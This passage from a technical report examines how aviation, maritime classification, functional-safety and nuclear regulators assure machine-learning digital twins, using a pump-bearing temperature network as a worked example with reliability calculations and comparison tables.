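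The evidence matters far more if the airline wants to keep bearings in service beyond 4,000 hours. Suppose a bearing has run for 3,900 hours, the estimator predicts failure at 4,900, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 hours. To keep the chance of failure before replacement at 1%, the airline has to allow a margin of 2.33 × 300, or about 700 hours, and replace the bearing at 4,200 hours. If the accepted chance is 0.1%, the margin grows to about 930 hours and the airline has to replace the bearing at 3,970 hours, so the prediction does not support an extension. These margins also assume that the standard deviation is right for old bearings, which have the fewest records because technicians have always removed bearings at 4,000 hours.

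An airborne version might run on the aircraft's computer and slow the pump when it predicts that the bearing will soon fail. It would then be a Level 2 system and part of the aircraft's approved design. The table compares this version with a ground-based one that extends the replacement limit.

| Demand | On the ground, extending the limit | On board, slowing the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety question | Could the bearing fail before replacement? | Could a wrong estimate remove cooling in flight, or fail to protect the bearing? |
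| Formal route | Tool qualification, unless someone verifies the output independently | Certification with the aircraft or as a change to it |
| Target hardware | Check that the installed model is the one tested | Prove timing, memory use and accuracy on the aircraft's computer |
| Human role | An engineer who knows the estimator's limits and can order an inspection | A crew with suitable alerts, training and a way to override |
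| Monitoring | Compare estimates with the wear on replaced bearings | The same, with flight records and detection of inputs outside the approved range |
| Update | Controlled change to the tool | Controlled change to the approved design |

Run-time assurance could reduce the evidence required for the airborne network if a simple thermometer and a verified backup can protect the bearing without the network. A remaining-life estimate made on the ground is harder to protect this way because no instrument measures remaining life directly.

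The rules for the ground-based tool could still change substantially. EASA's guidance already includes a use case on scheduling corrosion inspections according to how airlines use their aircraft. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the new rules, lists the regulation on continuing airworthiness among those EASA intends to amend, and maintenance organisations among those affected. Until those amendments exist, an airline could meet the proposed criterion by having a technician inspect every bearing before extending its life. Each inspection would use some of the time the estimator was meant to save, but it would also provide one of the labels needed to check the estimator.

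## What ship, offshore and energy certifiers require of digital twins

Private organisations called classification societies do much of the checking of ships and offshore platforms. They began as a service to insurers. According to *Development, verification and certification of a digital twin*, Lloyd's Register opened in 1760 and printed its first register of ships in 1764, so that insurers and merchants could judge the condition of the ships they used. Several societies now also certify digital twins under largely voluntary schemes. The published parts of these schemes cover how developers should build and maintain a twin in much more detail than how accurate a machine-learning component must be.

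### Rules, notations, approvals and recommended practices

If the cooling pump is in a ship's engine room, the ship's owner faces both legal requirements and class rules. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, enforces the legal requirements, most of which come from international conventions. One example is the yearly test of the ship's voyage data recorder, the marine counterpart of an aircraft's flight recorder. A classification society sets the class rules, and the owner must follow them to keep the ship in that society's class.

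A class notation is an addition to a ship's class that records a special feature, such as an approved monitoring system. Owners choose whether to apply for a notation, but they must keep meeting its conditions to retain it. A type approval covers the design of a product, so a manufacturer can sell many copies without a full assessment of each. Type approvals usually expire. For example, DNV (2025) lists a certificate for one model of voyage data recorder that is valid until June 2030.

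An approval in principle is weaker because it assesses a concept, often before the details exist. *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports that DNV gave one to a kit for making vessels autonomous. The manufacturer calls it a world first under DNV's rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The approval does not by itself allow any particular ship to sail with the kit.

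A recommended practice becomes binding only when a buyer and a supplier write it into their contract, and DNV presents its practice for digital twins as a reference for such contracts. The ship's owner could therefore install the pump's twin as an advisory tool without following that practice, although other rules, such as those on cyber security, might still apply.

### What DNV asks from concept to operation

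The 2023 edition of DNV-RP-A204, *Assurance of digital twins*, replaced the October 2020 edition. Only subscribers can read the full text, but DNV's summaries and several papers describe its main requirements.

The demands depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. DNV says in *Taking digital twins from hype to real value* that the criticality of the application determines the work processes and technical requirements. *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations* (Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen, 2023) describes the same principle in the 2020 edition, where the effort is proportional to the consequence of a wrong decision. Safety-critical twins must also meet the relevant safety standards. A pump twin used only to schedule the yearly inspection would need less evidence than one used to allow the pump to run at 84 °C.

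DNV's public summaries contain no numerical limits on error or coverage. The buyer and supplier have to work these out from the decision, as with the 1.04 °C tolerance on the pump's mean residual, and put them in the contract.

DNV (2023) lists five topics: the maturity of the organisations that develop and maintain the twin, the quality of the twin, the risk of relying on its information, its integration and deployment, and its operation and maintenance. Developers first define what the twin is for, then write a specification for each model. Björklund and colleagues say the specification should state the intended use, the required accuracy, the data quality the model needs and any simplifications. "Qualification" is DNV's term for providing evidence that the model meets this specification. For the pump's network, the specification would include the water temperature range of 5 to 24 °C and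 a maximum error for the thermometer.

DNV assesses the organisation because even an accurate network is of little use if nobody investigates its alarms. Roy Ruså of Petoro, which manages the Norwegian state's oil and gas holdings, made a similar complaint in the trade magazine E&P, saying that a twin's quality may be fine while too little effort goes into preparing its users.

DNV's *A scalable and broadly accepted methodology will benefit all parties*, written while the method was still under development, uses quality indicators to continuously assess the data, algorithms and output of a twin in service. People also reassess the twin's functions periodically and examine changes to the asset. A CUSUM of the pump's residuals could serve as one of the indicators, and a new bearing would be a reason to reassess the twin.

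This structure comes from an older DNV practice for unproven hardware, which companies have used on hundreds of technologies. It also suits software whose behaviour stays fixed, but it is harder to apply to a network that is retrained every few months, because each version is in effect a new product.

### How often to requalify a twin

Björklund and colleagues think some twins don't need continuous updating. In their theoretical case, a battery on the seabed has to close a safety valve if power from the surface fails. To show that the battery's control software is safe, engineers connect it to a twin of the battery and simulate drifting sensors, overheating and corrupt messages. If a run comes close to breaking a safety requirement, the test program changes the settings to make a violation more likely and runs the simulation again.

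An online copy of the twin follows the real battery and detects when the two differ. An offline copy with the latest parameters is used to test each new version of the control software. Björklund and colleagues recommend updating the twin periodically or after particular events, and basing the amount of requalification on the change the twin needs.

They also want the models to come from physical principles, with documented evidence for leaving out any parameter, because the twin has to be right about rare faults that no experiment can fully cover. A purely learned model would have great difficulty with these faults, since its training data would contain few or none of them. Haugen works for DNV, but this requirement is the authors' own conclusion for this use, not a general DNV ban on learned models.

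### The companion practices

DNV has separate practices for the parts of a twin. The table applies them to the pump.

| Practice | Subject | What it would cover in the pump's twin |
|---|---|---|
| DNV-RP-0317 | Sensor systems | Whether the thermometer and flow meter suit their purpose |
| DNV-RP-0497 | Data quality | Missing, late or wrong readings, and who corrects them |
| DNV-RP-0513 | Simulation models | A physics simulation that supplies training data |
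| DNV-RP-0510 | Data-driven applications | How engineers build, test, install and monitor the network |
| DNV-RP-0665 | Machine learning | The network as a learned component |
| DNV-RP-0671 | AI-enabled systems | The network together with the controller, operators and fallback |

The data-quality practice dates from 2017. E&P describes its three parts as an organisation's ability to maintain good data, the measurement of data quality, and the risk of using the data. The third part matters because how serious a gap in the records is depends on the decision being made. For example, ten missing pump readings hardly affect a yearly average but would hide a fast rise in temperature.

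DNV defines activities meant to establish trust in a simulation model before anyone relies on it. Its practice for data-driven applications covers a model's development, testing, installation and monitoring. DNV's *Taking AI and other digital technologies from hype to real value* announced an update to this practice for early 2024, emphasizing classical AI. The practice overlaps with DNV's machine-learning practice, so a contract for the pump's twin should state which of the two applies to the network.

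According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the machine-learning practice also refers to those on twins, sensors and data quality, and the practice on AI-enabled systems refers to the machine-learning one. The AI-enabled systems practice, from September 2023, includes ways to strengthen knowledge of how the whole system behaves. It is probably the most relevant of the set to a failure like the lagging Kalman filter, where each part of the pump's twin passed its own test but the complete chain was wrong.

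### The first statement of compliance

In 2023, according to DNV, Cognite Data Fusion became the first software platform to comply with the practice. It collects and links data from many industrial sources and makes them available to digital twins, but it is not itself the twin of any particular asset.

DNV told Oil IT Journal (2023) that its experts had examined 16 aspects, including cyber security, data quality, sensor systems, software development, change management and the maturity of the organisation. They interviewed staff, reviewed documents, watched demonstrations and carried out audits. DNV's statement, issued on 30 March 2023, lists its assumptions and conclusions.

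An owner who builds the pump's twin on this platform gets evidence that the software beneath it is well managed. The statement can't show that the bearing temperatures are right, because DNV didn't assess the network or the pump. DNV also said that the contracts between Cognite and its customers would govern the risks and warranties of using the platform.

### Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas, ABS and ClassNK

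Lloyd's Register grants approval in four stages, called Digital Twin Ready, Approved, Commissioned and Live. PortNews' *LR Digital Twin approval for Samsung Heavy Industries* describes Ready as an assessment of the developer's engineering and software methods. Lloyd's Register's *Class goes digital* explains that a supplier receives Approved for a twin that represents a specific asset accurately and reliably enough. The ship's operator receives Commissioned when it starts using the approved twin, after a check that the twin works safely with the ship's other systems.

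This division makes it fairly clear what each certificate shows. In 2021 the society approved Samsung Heavy Industries' approach to AI-enabled monitoring of rotating machinery, the case most similar to the pump. But MarineLink reports that the society applied the first stage, so the approval covered how Samsung develops such systems, not the accuracy of a trained model on a ship. Lloyd's Register's *Digital ships* says the society is updating the underlying procedures.

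*Data-centric Evaluation* (2024), from the French classification society Bureau Veritas, is one of the most detailed schemes. A ship can earn the notation DATA-CENTRIC if software regularly checks selected equipment against reference values between surveys. Bureau Veritas must type-approve both the onboard and the shore software, certify the company that runs the tests, and approve the test procedures. The notation then depends on an initial survey and periodic surveys after that.

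The software classifies each completed test as satisfactory, a category A non-compliance or a category B non-compliance. Category A means a breach of the society's requirements, such as losing steering control of a thruster. Category B includes early wear that has not yet impaired the equipment, and would probably include a pump bearing that runs 1 °C too hot. The applicant submits the reference values for approval but the method of calculating results only for information. Most of the risk in a learned component lies in that method, so controlling the risk would depend largely on how thoroughly the separate type approval examines it.

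The scheme excludes surveys that international conventions require. It also excludes tests that use a temporarily connected, separate device to introduce faults, unless that device has type approval as part of the equipment.

Bureau Veritas' newest text on learned functions, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), mentions predictive maintenance of marine engines as a possible use. It says that machine-learning systems need continuous monitoring and "dynamic adjustments" to remain accurate and reliable. EASA currently rules out learning during operation in certified environments. The two positions may differ less than they appear to, because an adjustment could also be a tested update that a person approves.

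Type approval can cover much, but not all, of the work for a notation. The engine maker Everllence says its approved monitoring software meets about 80% of the verification, validation and documentation requirements for the notation SMART(MH3) (*Bureau Veritas Certifies Everllence's PrimeServ Assist Digital Monitoring*, company announcement in The Maritime Executive, 2026). Shipowners have to supply the rest for each vessel. For a machine-learning component, the rest may include the most important evidence, because a network that is accurate on one engine can be wrong on another with different wear.

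The American classification society ABS also offers optional notations. Its *Guide for Smart Functions for Marine Vessels and Offshore Units* sets technical and survey requirements for functions such as monitoring the health of machinery. The guide was updated in December 2023, according to Offshore magazine's *AI can help operators leverage ‘smart data’*. ABS's *Smart PDA Cutsheet* says that suppliers go through an engineering review and then an audit at their site. It accepts diagnostic models based either on physics or on historical data, including machine-learning models. ABS's *SMART FAQs* adds that crews should have training and be able to receive the system's alerts.

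The Japanese society ClassNK certifies similar products. *Accelleron gains ClassNK digital certification* (Strong, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the society approved a set of tools for engine diagnostics and emissions.

Some classification societies have begun to use operating data and twins in their own inspections. Maritime Professional's *Lloyd’s Register, Latsco Chart New Digital Course for Ship Classification* (2025) describes a trial in which a team remotely tested the alarms, shutdowns and safety systems of a ship's auxiliary engine while the ship sailed to Singapore. *Digital Twins in Wind Energy* (2023) found that DNV's maritime division already used a twin in its class work, with five to ten full-time staff, although the twin had no real-time capability yet.

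### An approved twin of a voyage data recorder

The best-documented approval is for HermAce, a system from the marine electronics maker Furuno. Engineers normally have to board a ship once a year to test its voyage data recorder. HermAce reads the alarm messages that the recorder and other bridge equipment send over the ship's network and passes changes to engineers on shore, who could then test the recorder remotely.

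Lloyd's Register certified the developer as Ready in September 2020 and the twin as Approved in September 2022. The assessment started from the recorder's yearly test. The tasks in that test and a list of the ways a recorder can fail determined what the twin had to detect. Lloyd's Register's *Furuno's HermAce Remote VDR APT Service (Approval in Principle)* reports 192 such failure modes.

| Means of detection | Failure modes identified | Share of 192 |
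|---|---|---|
| Twin alone | 79 | 41% |
| Twin and remote engineer | 99 | 52% |
| Twin, remote engineer and video link | 154 | 80% |

Lloyd's Register considers the full service equivalent to the functional testing in the yearly test. The twin alone cannot cover 75 of the 154 failure modes that the service covers, so the approval applies to the combination of software, people and a camera.

Lloyd's Register says the verification simulated more than 1,000 normal and adverse cases and included dozens of tests with physical faults. *Development, verification and certification of a digital twin* describes two groups of tests. In the first, a program sent alarms 5 to 15 seconds apart. In the second, alarms arrived within milliseconds of each other, as they might if vibration or corrosion damaged several connections. The twin detected every fault in both groups.

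The third group added lost data, wrong headings and random characters. The twin could not handle these disturbances and detected the faults only after valid messages returned. Its perfect score therefore applies to faults that the equipment reports in readable messages. A recorder fault that also disrupted the network could go undetected until the disruption ended.

The paper also shows how much confidence a series of successes justifies. Let p be the probability that the twin responds correctly. Before testing, the paper describes p with a Beta(3, 2) distribution, whose mean is 0.6. After n tests without an error, the distribution becomes Beta(3 + n, 2), with mean

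(3 + n) / (5 + n).

After 100 successes, the mean is 0.98, but the probability that p exceeds 0.99 is only 28%. After 1,000 successes, that probability is above 99.9%.

This calculation treats every test as an independent sample of what happens in service, but scripted messages don't fit that assumption well. A fixed program that recognises an alarm once will nearly always recognise the same alarm again, so the thousandth repetition adds very little information. Testing a wider variety of faults would be more informative than running more tests.

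HermAce's fault detection does not seem to use machine learning. It splits each message into its fields and compares the alarm code with a list of known faults, and the society's AI register classes it under "model-based algorithms". The case is a useful precedent for defining what a twin must detect and testing it with deliberate faults. But it gives little evidence of how a society would judge a neural network, whose errors can depend on small differences between readings.

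Jeon and Theotokatos (2024) come closer to that problem in *A framework to assure the trustworthiness of physical model based digital twins*, a study of a marine engine. Their physics-based twin had validation errors within ±3%. They used it to generate data for a learned model, which detected anomalies with 98.8% accuracy and isolated them with 90.1% to 91.8%. A classification society would also need to know how closely the simulated anomalies resemble faults on real engines, because a learned model can score well on simulated faults and still miss real ones.

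HermAce's certificate doesn't remove the legal duty to test the recorder. The flag state has to accept the remote service as an alternative to the onboard test. Maritime London (2022) reported that the Marshall Islands had recognised the earlier approval in principle, which opened a path to certifying the service as a replacement.

The register entry gives no expiry date. According to the paper, an auditor from Lloyd's Register visits each year to review Furuno's procedures and renew the certificate. A yearly audit may be enough for a program that changes only when its developers release a new version. It would be too infrequent for the pump's network, because the bearing can wear enough between audits to make the predictions wrong.

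### When the author of the practice sells the assessment

DNV wrote the requirements in its practice, sells assessments against them and sells help with meeting them. DNV's *Supporting your organization with digital twin implementation* offers workshops, advice on choosing a product and a review of the customer's readiness. DNV therefore has some commercial reason to favour long procedures and to find that its own clients have followed them.

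DNV's partners also have an interest in the practice, because they would benefit from requirements that their own systems could meet. TechnipFMC, which supplies equipment for offshore fields, developed the method with DNV. The oil company Aker BP took part in the pilot projects and later worked with Cognite towards the first statement of compliance. Aker BP is also a DNV customer, and Digital Twin Hub describes DNV applying the practice to the company's NOA field. These companies know what a usable twin requires, which probably made the practice better.

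DNV says that ten pilot projects and a wide external consultation preceded the first edition of its practice. These steps help guard against requirements that suit only one company, but they aren't a check on individual assessments. For the Cognite assessment, DNV cited its qualified staff and the independence of the work, and said that its contract with Cognite governs its liability. The public can't easily check such an assessment because the practice is behind a subscription. Bureau Veritas, by contrast, has published its rules for data-centric evaluation on its website.

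Shipowners have long paid the societies that inspect and certify their ships. Flag states and port inspectors also check a ship's condition, but there is no comparable second check on a voluntary statement about a digital twin. A cautious buyer would hire an assessor that had not advised on the design and ask for the full assessment report.

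## What functional safety standards and nuclear regulators require

Makers of industrial safety equipment follow functional safety standards. These cover electrical and programmable systems that act when a situation becomes dangerous, such as a circuit that stops a pump when its bearing overheats. The main standard advises against AI in its more demanding applications, though a new edition should provide a way to use some machine-learning components. Nuclear regulators judge such components mostly under rules written for other technology.

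### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

The main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Manufacturers use it to certify products for many industries. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists the standards that adapt it to particular industries, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear plants.

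IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. The measure for a function that has to act less than once a year is the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
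|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The last column converts the hourly rates into years of continuous operation. If the cooling pump's bearing would overheat dangerously once every two years without protection, and the owner accepts one accident in 400 years, the protection can fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. That is a failure probability of 0.005, which falls in SIL 2.

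For hardware, owners can lower this probability by testing more often, because a hidden fault then stays undiscovered for less time. The usual approximation is

probability of failure ≈ (rate of hidden faults × time between tests) / 2.

A switch that develops two hidden faults per million hours and is tested yearly has an average probability of 0.0088 of failing when needed, which is too high for the pump. Testing it every six months halves this to 0.0044. Repeating the same test more often doesn't help with errors built into a frozen network, because the network produces the same wrong output from the same readings every time, and only new test conditions would reveal those errors.

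Lundteigen points out that failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure. Each SIL therefore also sets requirements for hardware design, programming, tools and working procedures, which become stricter at higher levels. Statistical tests alone would be hard to arrange for the pump. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100, the upper limit of SIL 2, would take the 299 failure-free tests calculated earlier. Nobody would overheat a real bearing that often, so engineers would have to use recorded or simulated signals, and the result would depend on how realistic the signals were.

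### AI in the 2010 edition

A table in the software part of IEC 61508 classes AI as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). At SIL 1, AI is "neither recommended nor not recommended" (*AI at work*, 2021).

The row covers a narrow use, which *AI at work* and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) both describe as AI for correcting faults. The pump's network only predicts a temperature, so a developer could argue that the row doesn't apply to it. Even if it does, a developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after justifying it and getting the assessor's agreement.

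Lundteigen reads the edition more strictly and concludes that it does not permit AI. Some of her reasons are the same as in aviation: a trained network's specification is only implicit in its data, and nobody can review the network as they would ordinary code. She adds that the network may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete. These objections apply to the pump's network regardless of what the row on fault correction covers, so a developer should probably plan for the stricter reading.

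Under IEC 61508, engineers determine a SIL and then apply the measures listed for it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that this can hardly work for machine learning and proposes an assurance case instead, which is an argument that the measures chosen for one system are sufficient. For the pump, the argument could combine limits on the inputs, a formal proof about the outputs, tests on hot days and an independent thermometer. Assessors would probably disagree more often about such an argument than about whether a developer used a listed technique.

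### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. It describes a way to classify uses of AI, starting with how a system uses it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
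| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A network stops the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't decide automatically | A network looks for drift in the safety thermometer |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A network helps engineers choose the temperature at which a simple switch stops the pump |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety function that can't decide automatically | A network helps engineers design a fault display |
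| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network changes how often the bearing gets hot |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it can't affect it | A network draws charts from a copy of the data |

The report then classifies the technology by whether known methods can assure it. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that establish the necessary properties. No such methods are known for Class III.

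A single component can contain parts that belong to different classes. The software library that does a network's multiplications can be Class I, because engineers can review it like any other program, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. The report offers no way to use Class III technology at Levels A1 to C. It also restricts systems at those levels to learning during development, so only a Level D system may keep learning in operation.

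### Three twins in the scheme

A twin that only advises maintenance staff belongs at Level D if its advice can't weaken the pump's protection. It moves to Level C if technicians use it to postpone tests of the emergency stop, because a fault in the stop could then remain hidden for longer.

A twin that tunes the pump's controller within fixed limits is usually at Level C, provided that a separate safety function protects the bearing. TR 5469 gives nearly the same example, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the shutdown fails one time in 200, and the tuning makes the bearing reach the shutdown temperature once every two years instead of once every ten, the expected time between accidents falls from 2,000 years to 400, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before. At Level C the network is not allowed to retrain itself every night, but engineers can install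 tested updates.

A twin that stops the pump when its network predicts overheating performs the safety function, so it is at Level A1. Its network might qualify as Class II, because engineers can verify it formally and check its predictions against measurements. A virtual sensor would be much harder to qualify as Class II, because it has no such measurements.

### The next editions

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications will turn the report's ideas into requirements. Part 1, which contains the requirements, was registered as a work item in May 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

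The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication. Voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition.

BSI's draft *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. This would give some learned components a route to certification that the 2010 edition lacks, but Part 1 offers no such route for Class III. The scope of the software part, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, mentions Class III, but the sentence is garbled and may be missing the words that exclude it. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, it will refer Class II developers to unfinished requirements.

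Under a note in the draft of Part 1, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A computer advertised as suitable for AI at SIL 2 may therefore be certified only for its hardware.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Unlike the standards, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is binding law. It sets health and safety requirements for designing and building machinery. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive.

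The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent third party to assess six categories of product. One category covers safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Another covers machinery with such a system built in. The advisory twin and the tuning twin would normally fall outside both categories, because a separate device performs the safety function. A network that stops the pump to protect workers and keeps learning afterwards is clearly covered.

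Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving is less clear. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because learning produced its behaviour, regardless of when that learning took place. The regulation's wording gives some support to the opposite view. A passage quoted by IBF Solutions requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that may arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which seems to describe change after sale. A manufacturer with a frozen network should ask a notified body before settling on a design.

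### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act originally set requirements for high-risk AI in machinery on top of those in the machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should not, in practice, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

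The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. Software intended only to optimise performance does not perform a safety function, so the tuning twin would not qualify on that ground. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. If the tuning twin could damage the bearing before the separate shutdown acted, the twin's stated purpose would not exempt it.

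Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that robust safety requirements are necessary where AI protects workers. The Machinery Regulation already requires third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components, but for up to 18 months notified bodies may have to do this without the more detailed requirements. This gap would exist even if machinery had stayed on its original list, because the same amendments postpone the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to the same date. The move does leave more to the Commission, which still has to write the requirements.

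### Evidence behind an industrial safety certificate

Lundteigen describes a conventional certificate that the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD issued for ABB's 800xA safety controller. The certificate covers the product's reliability, and a safety manual documents the working procedures. Engineers program the controller with a library of approved functions. One permitted language excludes loops in safety programs, and the programming tool blocks programs that break certain rules.

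This evidence would not transfer to a trained network because, as with aviation software, a correctly written program can still run useless weights. There seems to be no public certificate, with its supporting evidence, for an industrial safety function that depends on a trained network's accuracy. The safety certificate of a product that includes AI may be for a conventional function that works without the AI, so buyers should check which function the certificate names.

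### Nuclear regulators' positions

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* includes IEC 60880, which covers software in nuclear plants' most important safety systems, among the standards that rule out AI at high integrity levels. However, regulators look at the whole plant, and many proposed uses of digital twins are outside those systems.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied digital twins with Idaho and Oak Ridge National Laboratories. The project's reports, starting with *The State of Technology of Application of Digital Twins* (2021), survey the technology and the regulatory questions it raises but set no requirements. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) ranks uses of AI by how autonomous the system is, from giving people insight to acting without them.

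US rules already affect model updates. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator change a plant without prior approval only if the change meets certain criteria. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. Replacing a network that only schedules inspections would probably meet that criterion. If the network decided when to stop a safety-related pump, the operator would first have to show that the new version met it, which is difficult when nobody can reliably estimate the old version's failure rate.

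The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects developers of computer-based safety systems to show production excellence, meaning that they followed good standards throughout development. It also expects independent confidence-building, such as tests by people outside the development team. Production excellence is the harder of the two to show for a learned component, because the established standards were written for conventional software.

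In September 2024 these two regulators and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles and creates no new requirements. The regulators advise developers to consider the consequences of a failure and the AI's degree of autonomy. They also discuss human factors, system architecture and management of the AI throughout its life, and acknowledge that there are no AI standards specific to nuclear power.

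### A nuclear precedent without a learned model

The NRC has accepted one method that resembles a digital twin. Nuclear plants traditionally recalibrate their pressure transmitters during refuelling shutdowns, although many turn out not to need it. In 2021 the NRC approved a report by Analysis and Measurement Services on using measurements taken during operation to decide which transmitters need recalibration. A plant that wants to use the method must still apply to change its licence.

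The basic comparison does not need a learned model. Plants have several transmitters measuring the same pressure, and analysts compare each one with the group's average. If the pump's bearing had four thermometers and one began to read 2 °C too high, the average would rise by 0.5 °C. The faulty thermometer would then read 1.5 °C above the average and the others 0.5 °C below it. If all four drifted by 2 °C together, the comparison would show no difference, so some conventional calibrations are still needed to check for shared drift.

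In 2000 the NRC accepted the general idea of monitoring sensors during operation, subject to conditions, and it later sponsored a technical review that included neural networks and other models fitted to plant data. The method approved in 2021 is a precedent for replacing scheduled checks with continuous comparison. It gives little support to a twin with only one thermometer and a neural network, because the network's predictions are not independent measurements.

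### Matching the evidence to the risk

Engineers who have no applicable standard for a learned component can still decide how much evidence a use deserves. ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for models of medical devices, gives a procedure:

1. State the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model does and what other evidence people will have.
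3. Rate the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together these give the model risk.
4. Set a goal for each of 13 credibility factors, such as the quality of the software, the range of test conditions and the relevance of the tests to the intended use. Higher risk calls for stricter goals.
5. Gather the evidence and judge whether it is sufficient.

NASA-STD-7009, first issued in 2008 after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, also ties a model's importance to its influence and the consequences of an error. NASA's engineers then score the model from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation and the robustness of the results. Separate scores can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. The pump's network might score 4 for verification, because a program has proved its output limits, but 1 for validation near 84 °C, where there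 are few readings.

Neither document sets numerical limits for a pump. One reasonable application would be:

| Use of the pump twin | Influence | Consequence of an error | Proportionate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a date for an inspection that will happen anyway | Low | Low: a badly timed inspection | An acceptance test and a monthly check of the residuals |
| Lets the pump run hotter, while an independent switch can stop it | Medium | Medium: lost output or a damaged bearing | Mean residual within 1.04 °C in each operating regime, checks on interval coverage, and a test of the whole chain after every update |
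| Stops the pump to protect people, with no other protection | High | High: injury | All of the above, with formal proofs, at least 299 failure-free simulated demands for a SIL 2 target, and independent assessment |

The method was designed mainly for models based on physics, so some of its factors don't suit a neural network. Discretisation error, for example, comes from dividing space and time into small steps, which the pump's network doesn't do. An engineer would replace it with a factor such as how well the training data cover the operating conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft guidance for AI models used in drug applications makes a similar adaptation and also bases model risk on influence and consequence.

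The ratings depend on judgement, and the model's influence can change while the network stays the same. Adding an independent switch lowers that influence, because a wrong prediction no longer decides the outcome alone. If technicians stop measuring the bearing by hand because the twin has been right for two years, its influence rises, and evidence that was sufficient for the original use may no longer be enough.
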